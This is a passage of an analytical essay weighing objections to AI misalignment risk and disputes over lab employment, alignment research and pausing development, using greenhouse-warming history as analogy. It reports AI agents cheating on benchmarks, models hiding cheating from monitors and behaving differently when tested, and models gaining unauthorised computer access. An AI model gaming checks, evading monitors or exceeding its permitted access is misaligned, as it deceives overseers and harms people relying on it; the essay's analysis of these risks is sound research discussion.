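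In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one open model but found much weaker effects on others. They suspect newer models had less room to improve and needed better training data than the researchers could supply. Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that recent models remain relatively weak at corrigibility (the willingness to accept correction), the trait that matters most if other corrections fail.

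The best reply is that all these successes depend on being able to recognise a failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of tasks whose results people cannot reliably judge. An AI could produce convincing safety work with errors that neither people nor other AIs notice, giving developers unjustified confidence. Chen and colleagues chose failures with established public tests partly because work on failures without them is hard to supervise. Even so, their agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for instance by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

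Correction can also hide a failure. Suppose a model cheats in 20 of 100 attempts at a task, and a monitor can detect only ten of those cases. Developers penalise the detectable cheating until the model stops doing it. If honest work and undetectable cheating keep their relative frequencies, undetectable cheating rises from 10% to about 11% of all attempts, while the measured rate of cheating falls from 10% to zero. Undetectable cheating rises further if it scores better than honest work.

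Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, propose a way to avoid this problem. They confine what a model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters and delete that set after training. In small models with simple monitors, the deletion also prevented cheating that the monitors had missed, which counts in favour of Belrose and Pope.

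More capable models may be harder to test reliably. When Højmark and colleagues openly described conflicting preferences in a prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in one case treated the conflict as a test and sided with the users for that reason. They selected the example for its clarity, so it does not show how common such behaviour is. Apollo Research has moved its main effort from testing current models to studying how training produces their goals. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says that tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

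As an argument about future systems, the case from correctability probably relies on the wrong measurement, as the argument from Koch's tube experiment did. The evidence shows how well developers can fix failures they can see, but the third premise is about failures they can't see. Still, fixing visible failures is more closely related to fixing hidden ones than absorption in a tube was to heat leaving the atmosphere. A method that works on unseen tests and larger models has at least some chance of working in situations that nobody can check. The objection is therefore a reason to lower the estimate of the risk, but not to zero.

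Researchers could test it by measuring the grader gap in the same model before and after safety training, then repeating this with increasingly capable models. If safety training closes the gap and it stays closed, developers are correcting the model's aims. If scores on ordinary safety tests improve while the gap stays open, developers are mainly teaching the model what graders want to see.

### "Counting bad goals proves nothing"

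Some versions of the alignment argument rely on counting possible goals. A system with almost any long-term goal might behave well in training so that people would leave it free to pursue that goal later. Its developers would want few of these goals, so a system that does well in training is likely to have a bad one.

Belrose and Pope rejected this reasoning in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024). They pointed out that the same kind of count would wrongly predict that neural networks cannot learn anything general. Suppose a network has to answer yes or no to questions that are each described by ten yes-or-no facts, which makes 1,024 possible questions. If it trains on half of them, 2⁵¹² different rules fit the training answers perfectly, but only one also gets all the remaining questions right. A rule picked at random from those that fit would get about half the remaining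 questions right. Real networks often do much better, because training doesn't pick rules at random.

Defenders of the counting argument have replied that they never meant it so literally. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who set out a version of it in a 2023 report, called his version "hazy". He thought that because many goals could lead to deception, the possibility should be taken seriously unless there was reason to think training would avoid those goals. This claim is more modest, but how likely deception is still depends on what training favours.

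A better reply is to give up the count and study training directly. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal and leads to high scores without roundabout reasoning. Simplicity is also a common explanation of why networks generalise well, but it does not always lead them to the intended goal. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to collect a coin that always lay at the right end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the program still ran to the right, because it had learned a general rule that was not the one they intended.

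The objection is probably sound, so nobody should rely on a bare count. It resembles Sir George Simpson's objection to Callendar, which was mostly right about the early warming but did not undermine the physics of carbon dioxide. The alignment argument does not need the count, because Soubki et al. and Højmark et al. measured what training produced in particular models.

It would help to count the goals that models actually learn. Researchers could train a hundred models from different random starting points until they all scored equally well, then put them in situations where the intended goal and likely proxies call for different actions. The second premise would look much weaker if nearly all the models followed the intended goal, and stronger if many followed a proxy, regardless of how many goals are possible.

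### "AI will spread slowly, like other technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world greatly, but over decades. A new method must first become a useful product, then people must learn to use it, and then organisations must rearrange their work around it. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines. Safety rules slow adoption further where mistakes could do serious harm.

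Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system would have to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone gave it control of something important, and that any bad goals would probably show up along the way. They therefore regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They would put more effort into defences outside the model, such as limiting what a system can access and monitoring what it does.

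LeCun's argument, as Koçak and colleagues describe it, has a similar conclusion but relies on competition. He expects knowledge of breakthroughs to spread through the industry so quickly that nobody gains a lasting advantage. He also expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AIs, as filters block spam, because countermeasures have always followed new technology. Yampolskiy replies that countermeasures help only if people survive the first failure.

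LeCun's version comes closer to the old belief that the sea would absorb almost any amount of carbon dioxide. Society may be able to absorb powerful AI, but as with the sea, the question is how quickly. Suppose that the number of tasks in which people rely on a flawed system doubles every *D* years, and that people need *L* years to discover the flaw and correct it. By then their reliance on it has grown by a factor of

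**2^(L/D)**

Over a five-year correction, reliance on AI grows by about 40% if it doubles every ten years, and 32-fold if it doubles every year. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this, because their whole case is about how fast AI will spread. They also want governments and companies to build defences, and do not assume markets will provide them.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI could become dangerous before the rest of the economy adopts it. AI developers can use a new system on the day they finish training it, and AI already writes most of Google DeepMind's production code. A system might also affect the outside world before anybody adopts it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers during security testing. Anthropic had deliberately turned off some of the models'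 safeguards, and it blamed both poor security and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The incidents support each side a little, because the models could cause trouble without anybody deploying them, but better controls of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend might have prevented it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is probably sound for risks that grow with ordinary use, such as a hospital or a power company relying on a faulty system. It is weaker for systems that help build their successors, because the slow steps Narayanan and Kapoor describe mostly come after a system leaves the laboratory. Two measurements would help decide how far the objection holds. The first is how long organisations take to let AI use a new ability unsupervised in important work after it first appears in a laboratory, and whether that delay is shrinking. The second is whether the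 most serious incidents begin with customers or inside the companies that build the systems. Long delays and incidents that begin mostly with customers would support the objection.

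## Three present recommendations whose sign is disputed

In August 2026 the researcher Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team because he thought AI companies were about to impose an unprecedented risk on society. Evan Hubinger, who had managed him there, agrees with him about the mechanism but stayed. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, and Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, insists that he means it.

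People who share a fear of AI disagree about whether to do alignment research and whether to slow AI down. They mostly disagree about whether each would lower or raise the danger.

### Joining the companies to make AI safe

OpenAI's founders wrote in December 2015 that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading institution that put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". In an email that May, which came out in a later lawsuit, Sam Altman had told Elon Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. OpenAI's 2018 charter added a promise to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to human-level AI before OpenAI did.

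Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In a 2023 statement of its views, the company argued that some safety research is possible only on the most capable models, so people who care about safety need to have them. It has also described its existence as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have careful developers at the front than to leave the lead to others.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who set out the counting argument about deceptive AI in 2023, later made this choice himself. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained that he was leaving a grant-making foundation to help design the character and written principles of Anthropic's model Claude. That job exists only inside a company that trains such models.

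Each careful new lab risks speeding up the AI race. Worry about AI has already helped to produce three well-funded competitors. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran, and Google later bought the company. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety.

A rough model shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose a careful company has a chance *s* of being the first to build a dangerous system. The risk of catastrophe is *q* if it gets there first and *Q* if a rival does. By entering, it also hurries everyone and so adds an amount *d* to the risk. Entering lowers the total risk if

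**s × (Q − q) > d**

If the company has a one in three chance of being first, and its risk is 15% compared with 20% for its rivals, the benefit on the left side is about 1.7 percentage points. A small increase in risk from extra haste would cancel that. If the rivals copy the company's precautions and cut their own risk from 20% to 18%, the total benefit rises to 3 points.

When the companies answer that someone would build it anyway, they are in effect claiming that *d* is small. This argument has some force, since Google had the money and the researchers before OpenAI existed. Anthropic also says it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and held it back from release. But *d* includes the time companies have to stop and check, as well as the date when dangerous AI arrives. Another competitor reduces that time for every company, even if the date hardly changes.

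The resignations of autumn 2026 bear mainly on the gap between *Q* and *q*. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September. He said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers had left with similar warnings before, but this time important employees who were staying at Anthropic publicly agreed that the companies might be racing towards catastrophe.

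Benton makes the same complaint about competition. OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and he thinks Anthropic had avoided an equally severe incident partly through luck. If the gap between careful and careless developers is two points instead of five, the company in the example does good only if its haste adds less than about 0.7 points.

People who resign are a self-selected group, so their number is weak evidence of what most employees think. Their testimony is still useful because they saw the pressure from inside, and many gave up money to describe it. Some also had constructive proposals. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left and argued that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

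In October the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio asked the remaining employees to follow. In an open letter in the newsletter Transformer, Bengio (2026) grants that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claim that the United States must build advanced AI before China does, and each company's claim that only it would use the technology morally. He says no country or company is ready to build it safely.

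Bengio admits he ignored warnings for years because he wanted to continue work he loved. He also has an interest in the outcome, since he runs LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safer AI and needs staff. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. Critics reply that the leading companies are advancing so fast, and matching them costs so much, that his alternative may arrive too late to matter (*Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, 2026).

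The usual reason to stay, which Benton heard from colleagues, is that "other, less conscientious people" would take their place. This is often true when one employee leaves, but less so when a hundred leave together, because a company cannot quickly replace that many experienced people. A resignation can also have effects that hiring a replacement does not undo. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the days after Coxon's statement, public attention to AI risk surged and heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, but it does not establish how much of this Coxon caused.

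Coxon described a kind of fatalism among his former colleagues. They assumed the race would happen whatever they did, so they tried to make their own part of it as safe as possible. If enough people at every company reason this way, their assumption helps cause the race.

Founding a company and working at one are also different decisions. A founder is responsible for adding a competitor, but an employee who joins ten years later mostly is not, so the employee's effect depends more on the job. Someone whose main task is to make a model easier to sell probably speeds up the race. An employee who can delay a dangerous release, or tell outsiders about it, is harder to replace with someone who would do the same. The case for founding another frontier company now looks weak, because many already exist and the careful ones are racing too, despite their precautions.

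### The climb to Armageddon

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that alignment research may increase the danger it is meant to reduce. They ask the reader to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb high enough for the fall to kill her, so it would be kinder to refuse.

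Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety work raises the level of power that AI will have reached when it first fails.
4. Nobody should do what they expect to make things worse.

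It follows that nobody should do the safety work. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

They give three reasons for claiming that failure is certain. First, safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, so their reliability is limited. Second, safety requires precision, whereas a powerful system can do harm by acting almost at random. They compare this to darts, where the bullseye gets disproportionately harder to hit as it shrinks. Third, if AI's power to protect and its power to harm grow together, chance will eventually put the power to harm ahead when both are very great.

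These are good reasons to expect failures. But an event that has some chance of happening every year is not bound to happen if the chance keeps falling. Suppose that the damage a failure would do grows by about 10% a year, and call the damage from a failure today 1. If failures occur at a constant rate *h* a year, and *h* is greater than the growth rate *g*, the expected damage from the first failure is

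**h / (h − g)**

Cutting *h* then raises the expected damage, as Cappelen and colleagues argue. The table also includes cases in which safety work lowers the rate over time.

| Rate of failure | Chance that AI ever fails | Expected damage from the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 a year, constant | 100% | 1.25 |
| 0.2 a year, constant | 100% | 2 |
| 0.5 a year, halving every ten years | 99.9% | no limit |
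| 0.5 a year, halving every two years | 76% | 0.96 |
| 0.5 a year, halving every year | 51% | 0.58 |

In this example, safety work does good only if it reduces the rate of failure about twice as fast as the damage grows. Slower progress is worse than none. Cappelen and colleagues would call the faster case "Optimistic Optimism", and they think it unlikely. Nobody has measured either speed for AI, so they have identified a real condition but haven't shown that safety work fails to meet it.

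The "No limit" entry in the table also points to a weakness in the premise that failures keep getting worse. A fall from 200 feet is hardly worse than one from 100, because both are fatal. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their argument stops applying at such a height, though they add that AI could do worse things than kill everyone. Someone who thinks the next generation of AI could already cause extinction should give the climber her chalk, because delay then makes the outcome little worse and gives people some more years of life.

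Not all safety work raises the level of power at the first failure. A test that blocks the release of a dangerous model is more like a rope that holds the climber at her present height than like chalk, which helps her go up. Cappelen and colleagues also discuss handles fixed to the rock, which help the climber up but give her something to grab when she slips, and they concede that these could be a great idea.

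They are less convincing about measures that limit the damage after a failure. Among other things, they worry that such measures could make the timing of failures more variable, even if the average stays the same. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure that is certain to happen in year 10 does 100 units of damage, while an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average. The arithmetic is right, but they give no evidence that limiting damage spreads failures out.

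Preventing a small AI failure could make the first failure a larger one, but that is a reason to allow the small failure only if it would prevent a later, larger one. In one thought experiment, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If only the village can be saved, saving it makes the first attack fifteen times deadlier, but people should obviously save it anyway, because the town and city will be attacked in either case.

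Safety work could increase the danger by preventing accidents that people would have learned from. A failure that kills 10,000 people might persuade governments to stop AI development, whereas a long period without accidents might attract investment and speed it up. This is the strongest form of the worry. Safety work that removes the visible signs of a flaw but leaves the flaw in place resembles the reflecting particles proposed in 1965, which would have hidden the warming without removing its cause.

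The argument is therefore a reason to be wary of that kind of work, but it gives little reason to oppose the rest. Someone who accepts it in full should want to stop the climb. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some AI research and limits on hardware among its possible implications.

### Nielsen's case against alignment as the goal

The physicist Michael Nielsen also thinks that much alignment research increases the danger, but for him failure is not the main problem. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, worries about what people could do with superintelligent systems that work as intended. His argument goes roughly like this:

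- A deep understanding of nature gives people power to do harm as well as good. Quantum mechanics led to modern materials and medicine, and also to nuclear weapons.
- There may be a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most of humanity. Superintelligent AI would find it much sooner than people would.
- An aligned system might refuse to help a murderous cult. But armies, rival companies and criminals will build or adapt systems that don't refuse.
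- Alignment makes AI more useful and acceptable, which brings in customers and money and speeds up the whole process.

Nielsen cites an experiment in which a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars retraining a published language model. The retrained model was far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. This is good evidence about models anyone can download, but weaker evidence about models a company keeps on its own computers. Nielsen would answer that somebody else will build one without safeguards.

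He compares today's disagreement with the one between Arrhenius and Ångström, who believed different simplified models and so disagreed about whether adding carbon dioxide would absorb more heat. The comparison doesn't fit his own dispute with alignment researchers, because he agrees with many of them that AI could destroy humanity but thinks their remedy makes this more likely.

Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, calls alignment "market-supplied safety", meaning safety that companies pay for because it helps them sell. Markets supply safety well when customers notice the harm at once, as in air travel, where deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in fifty years. They do it badly when the harm is slow or falls on everyone, and his examples include carbon dioxide emissions. He wants more people to work on what the market neglects, such as laws, institutions and defences. He compares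 this with fire safety, which he thinks comes from better materials, surveillance and institutions rather than from guardrails on matches.

Alignment researchers have a strong reply. An uncontrolled superintelligence might kill everyone without any new weapon if people had already put it in charge of robots and infrastructure, and better laws against pandemic viruses would not prevent that. Nielsen accepts that control may be necessary but objects to making it the main goal. If it is necessary, though, someone has to work on it, and the question is how much that work speeds up AI development.

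Nielsen's point about the market implies that if companies would pay for a piece of alignment research anyway, one more volunteer adds little safety but also little speed. The work would then be a poor use of a career, but not harmful. Nielsen also makes a stronger charge, that many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction more likely, though he says he has never so desperately hoped to be wrong. That charge holds only if they brought forward something that would otherwise have come much later.

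The charge is most plausible for research that makes a model more pleasant or reliable to use. It is much less plausible for research that finds hidden faults, such as measuring how far a model follows its grader, because such findings give a company little to sell and may give it a reason to wait.

Nielsen attended OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015 and declined further involvement. He still has doubts about that decision and says he doesn't have a full plan for what people should do instead.

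### Did human feedback speed up the race?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the one piece of alignment research whose effect on the speed of AI development people have tried to estimate. People compare pairs of answers from a model, developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and the second model then scores the first model's answers during training. Paul Christiano began developing the method in the mid-2010s as a step towards aligning more capable systems. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT helpful and polite.

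Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), and a critic challenged him in the comments. The critic argued that human feedback was nearly the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model that never became as popular, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated that this race was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, and attributed most of it to human feedback.

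Christiano thought that training on examples of good conversations would have worked nearly as well. The underlying model had also improved greatly since GPT-3. The public had underestimated such models and would soon have found out, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4 a few months later.

He also objected that if everything that influences AI investment had effects this large, they would add up to far more than the total variation. He later withdrew part of this objection because, for independent causes, the squares of the effects add up to the square of the total variation. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes can each move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

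Christiano and the critic were closer than they had seemed once they put numbers on their disagreement. The critic estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 to $500 billion, so another $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. Christiano thought that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by perhaps one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, reasoning that much of the new money would go directly towards the most capable systems.

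If a year of preparation lowers the danger by two percentage points, losing one to four weeks raises it by 0.04 to 0.15 points, and losing 8 to 16 weeks raises it by 0.3 to 0.6 points. Even on the critic's view, human feedback caused only part of that loss. It did harm on balance only if it lowered the danger by less than these amounts. But both men thought that drawing more people and companies into the field might matter more than the lost weeks, and they did not estimate that effect.

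While they were arguing, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved so badly with users that the critic called it "economically unviable". The critic inferred that human feedback had made the difference between a product and a failure. That inference depends on a guess, by someone outside Microsoft, that the company had trained Sydney without human feedback. The two chatbots also differed in other ways. For example, users could plant text on the web for Sydney to find.

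The critic's stronger objection was that some researchers defended the work by saying both that it did no harm, because others would do it anyway, and that it was valuable, because others would not. Both claims can be true only if the method arrives early enough to help without changing when products appear. Christiano thought other researchers would have used human feedback without him. He did regret having expected more ambitious methods, such as having models debate each other, to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they needed.

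Christiano thought the best argument against his and his colleagues' work was that people worried about safety had helped to train language models at all. This again raises the disputed question of whether such people should work at AI companies.

### Slowing development down

The case for slowing down is that safety research and institutions need time. Benton thinks that just holding progress at today's pace, instead of the much faster pace companies are aiming for, could be a success. Yudkowsky now wants nations to ban the development of superintelligence.

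Nick Bostrom, whose ladder of arguments about nanotechnology repeatedly reversed his conclusion, has made the most detailed case for limiting any delay in building superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares building it to a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure ageing and disease. Yudkowsky used nearly the same figure in 1996, when he was calling for haste.

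Bostrom starts with a choice between building it now and never building it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. With superintelligent medicine they might die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do today, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the machine kills everyone, building it raises life expectancy when

**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. The limit is so high because the calculation treats it as fair to trade one's life for a 1-in-35 chance of living 35 times as long. Bostrom knows that few people would accept such a bet, and he also works through cases in which each extra year counts for less the more years one already has.

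Waiting is a better option than never building it. Let *p* be the risk now and *r* the yearly rate at which safety work reduces it. Let *m* be the yearly death rate now, 1/40, and *n* the rate after success, 1/1,400. In Bostrom's simplest model with timing, the best time to wait is

**t = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r) / (m − n)]**

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best not to wait. So building at once can be best in the model even at a 95% risk, because if safety work achieves nothing, waiting only lets more people die first.

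All of this counts only people now alive. Someone who cares mainly about the generations that could follow would do a different sum. Waiting a little longer removes a share *r* of the remaining risk, but it also exposes humanity to a yearly chance *h* of going extinct in some other way. The gain and the loss are equal when the risk from the machine has fallen to

**p = h / (h + r)**

The table compares the two sums, with *h* set at 0.1% a year for illustration.

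| Risk now | Yearly fall in that risk | Best wait, counting people now alive | Best wait, counting mainly future generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | 16 years |
| 20% | 1% | none | 79 years |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 7 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9 years | 38 years |

Two people can therefore agree on the danger and on how fast research reduces it, and still differ by decades about when to build. Neither thinks extinction is acceptable, but they disagree about whose lives count and what to compare the outcome with.

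The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to this in *Full speed ahead!*. He points out that Bostrom's new paper leaves out the far future, though Bostrom's earlier work helped make the case for caring about it. He also thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand years of life. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds a superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

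In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that anyone who wants the best overall date for superintelligence has to consider factors beyond those in the paper. He had planned to analyse the question in terms of extinction risk, but left that for future work, which he might never do. Häggström thinks a writer as influential as Bostrom is responsible for which half of the analysis he publishes first. That is a fair complaint about the paper's likely effect, but it doesn't make the mathematics wrong.

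When a pause happens may matter as much as how long it lasts. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because they can then study the system itself. He suggests that this rapid progress might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of slower gains. He summarizes his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his cases it is best to pause for a few months or years at the stage before wide release, and in some it is worth hurrying to reach that stage.

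The first half of that advice is close to Good's in 1965 and has a similar weakness. It works only if the developers who arrive quickly can then stop. Bostrom himself says it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is a few months. A company that pauses for longer than its lead lets someone else finish first.

### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could make things worse. The best known is that computing power could accumulate during the pause. If governments stop developers from training larger models but chip makers keep producing, the first model after the pause can be much larger than the last one before it. If the computing power available for training doubles every year, developers could use eight times as much in one step after a three-year pause. Without the pause, they would have reached that level in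 three doublings, with a chance to notice trouble after each.

Governments could reduce this danger by limiting chips as well as models, and by lifting the limit gradually. Companies would probably also buy fewer chips if they could not use them to train larger models. But they would still buy some to run existing models, so a long pause would leave at least some surplus.

A second danger is that work moves to less careful developers. A national ban might send it abroad, and an exemption for national security might move it into the military. This danger depends on the same quantities as the argument about founding a careful company. A pause gives riskier developers a larger share of the race if it stops only the careful ones, but not if it stops everyone.

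Bengio recalls that the United States proposed international control of nuclear weapons in 1946 and that the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. Nielsen offers the more hopeful example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the American bomb project during the war and later helped found the Pugwash conferences. Those conferences helped make nuclear treaties possible, but only after the weapons existed. An AI treaty that came after the first superintelligence would be too late if that system kills everyone.

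Calls for a pause can also come too early. If companies ignore them and nothing terrible happens, people may stop listening, much as the cooling that began in the 1940s counted against Callendar. If a short pause is adopted, it could turn into a permanent ban, and enforcing it worldwide could require dangerous surveillance and control.

A pause would also delay the benefits of AI. If a superintelligence could prevent all the deaths that now occur, about 62 million people, or 0.75% of the world's population, would die in each year of delay. Counting only people now alive, a year's pause is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If the pause achieved nothing, those people would die without any reduction in risk, so the outcome depends heavily on what researchers do with the time.

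Bostrom's list shows how a pause could go wrong but not how likely each failure is, and several of the failures could not happen together. For example, a pause can't be both too weak to stop anyone and so strong that it never ends. He says that his analysis does not support any particular policy. If the leading developers all stopped for a limited time, and inspectors checked that their largest computing centres were idle, the pause would avoid many of the dangers he lists.

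The companies' leaders now say they want something of the sort. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the United Nations Security Council much the same as Bengio did when he addressed it in the autumn of 2026. Bengio does not think they act like people who believe they have a choice. Benton says that even if they are sincere, companies that agreed to hold back together could break competition law. He also doubts that governments will find the will to restrain AI while only the companies can see how fast it is advancing, so he went to work for METR, an independent organisation that tests how safe the companies' systems are.

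## What the greenhouse history supports for decisions now

Many people who fear AI already agree about the mechanism, so more evidence for it will not settle whether they should join an AI company, do alignment research or call for a pause. The earlier cases show which other parts of such advice failed and how people found out.

| Case | Mechanism | Timing | Valuation | Proposed action | What failed | What corrected it |
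|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius, 1896–1908 | Right | 3,000 years, later a few centuries | Good | None | Speed, and with it the valuation | Forecasts that allowed for growth, then evidence of harm |
| Ekholm, 1901 | Right | Thousands of years | Good | Burn shallow coal seams to prevent an ice age | Timing of the ice age | Better understanding of the Earth's orbit |
| Callendar, 1938 | Right | About 1 °C by 2200 | Good | None | Speed, and with it the valuation | Measurements of carbon dioxide |
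| US science advisers, 1965 | Right | 25% more carbon dioxide by 2000 | Possibly harmful | Scatter reflecting particles on the sea | Choice of action | A later panel's interest in renewable energy |
| Nierenberg's committee, 1983 | Right | Doubling after 2050 | Harmful, but manageable | More research before leaving fossil fuels | Cost of delay | Continued growth in emissions |
| Good, 1965 | Unproven | Before 2000 | Good, if the machine is docile | Build it early | Belief that people would keep control | His own doubts |
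| Yudkowsky, 1996–2000 | Unproven | By 2010 | Good | Build it as soon as possible | Belief that intelligence brings good goals | His own later reasoning |

The mechanism was correct in all five greenhouse cases. The most damaging mistakes were about timing, and measurements and better forecasts exposed them. Good and Yudkowsky changed their minds by reasoning alone, so their later views are no better tested than their earlier ones.

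### Where the comparison breaks down

The most obvious difference is speed. Greenhouse theory took more than a century to produce general agreement on what to do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, compares AI with seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968, but in 1984, 65% of Americans in one poll still opposed laws requiring people to wear them. Bommasani and colleagues think society has only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI.

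AI mistakes may be easier to undo than emissions at first, but impossible to undo after some point. A company can withdraw a model from its own computers in a day, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or switch off a system that has escaped human control.

AI also has no equivalent of Keeling's carbon dioxide record. Carbon dioxide mixes so well through the air that a few remote stations can measure the level for the whole planet, and scientists have used the same unit since 1958. AI researchers have many tests, but no single number measures how dangerous the world's AI systems are. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a review which found that many tests meant to measure harmlessness mostly measured a model's general ability.

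Unlike air, an AI model may behave differently when someone measures it. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models can often recognise when people are testing them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, researchers will see misbehaviour in 5% of them. If a later version recognises nine tests in ten, they will see it in 1%. The model will seem to have improved fivefold, although it still misbehaves in 10% of real tasks.

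AI is easier to manage than climate change in some ways. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a writer who has spent most of a career on climate change, points out that billions of people emit carbon dioxide, while only a handful of companies and perhaps a dozen or two governments matter most for advanced AI. The writer also thinks restraint is harder to argue for with AI, because nobody ever said fossil fuels would cure cancer. That understates the benefits of fossil fuels, which heated homes and powered hospitals. Asking people to use less of them also meant asking for a large sacrifice.

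A comparison can be useful despite such differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them use that history to describe a strategic problem precisely or to explain why an old solution would fail for AI, rather than to propose copying nuclear policy. The greenhouse history can serve the same purposes.

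### Warnings that deserved dismissal

People remember Arrhenius because his theory proved right. Anyone who studies only cases like his will conclude that experts are too quick to dismiss warnings. Many dismissed warnings were wrong:

- In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, large studies found no link, and ten of the study's authors later withdrew their support for its findings.
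- Researchers once linked coffee to cancer of the pancreas. No government restricted coffee, and later studies did not bear out the link.
- Religious groups have repeatedly prepared for the end of the world, which has not come.
- The Alabama newspaper of 1902 warned that coal smoke would bring the Earth close to the boiling point of water.

Some bad predictions also found a large audience. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. AI Impacts notes that Ehrlich, like people who worry about AI, was responding to a new and severe threat and expected little feedback along the way.

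Imagine 1,000 warnings of distant disaster, of which 50 are right. Experts dismiss 30 of the 50 true warnings and 900 of the 950 false ones. Historians could then write 30 books about prophets whom the experts ignored. Yet only 30 of the 930 dismissed warnings, or about 3%, were right. In this example, dismissal by experts makes a warning less likely to be true, because 5% of all the warnings were. (A 3% chance of human extinction would still justify a closer look.)

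Hansen and Tickner are much more reassuring about acting on warnings, concluding in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. They collected 88 cases in which critics said regulators had overreacted. About a third turned out to involve real risks, and for another third the science was unsettled. Only four were clearly false alarms: the American swine flu programme of 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and extra planting to make up for a maize disease that did not return.

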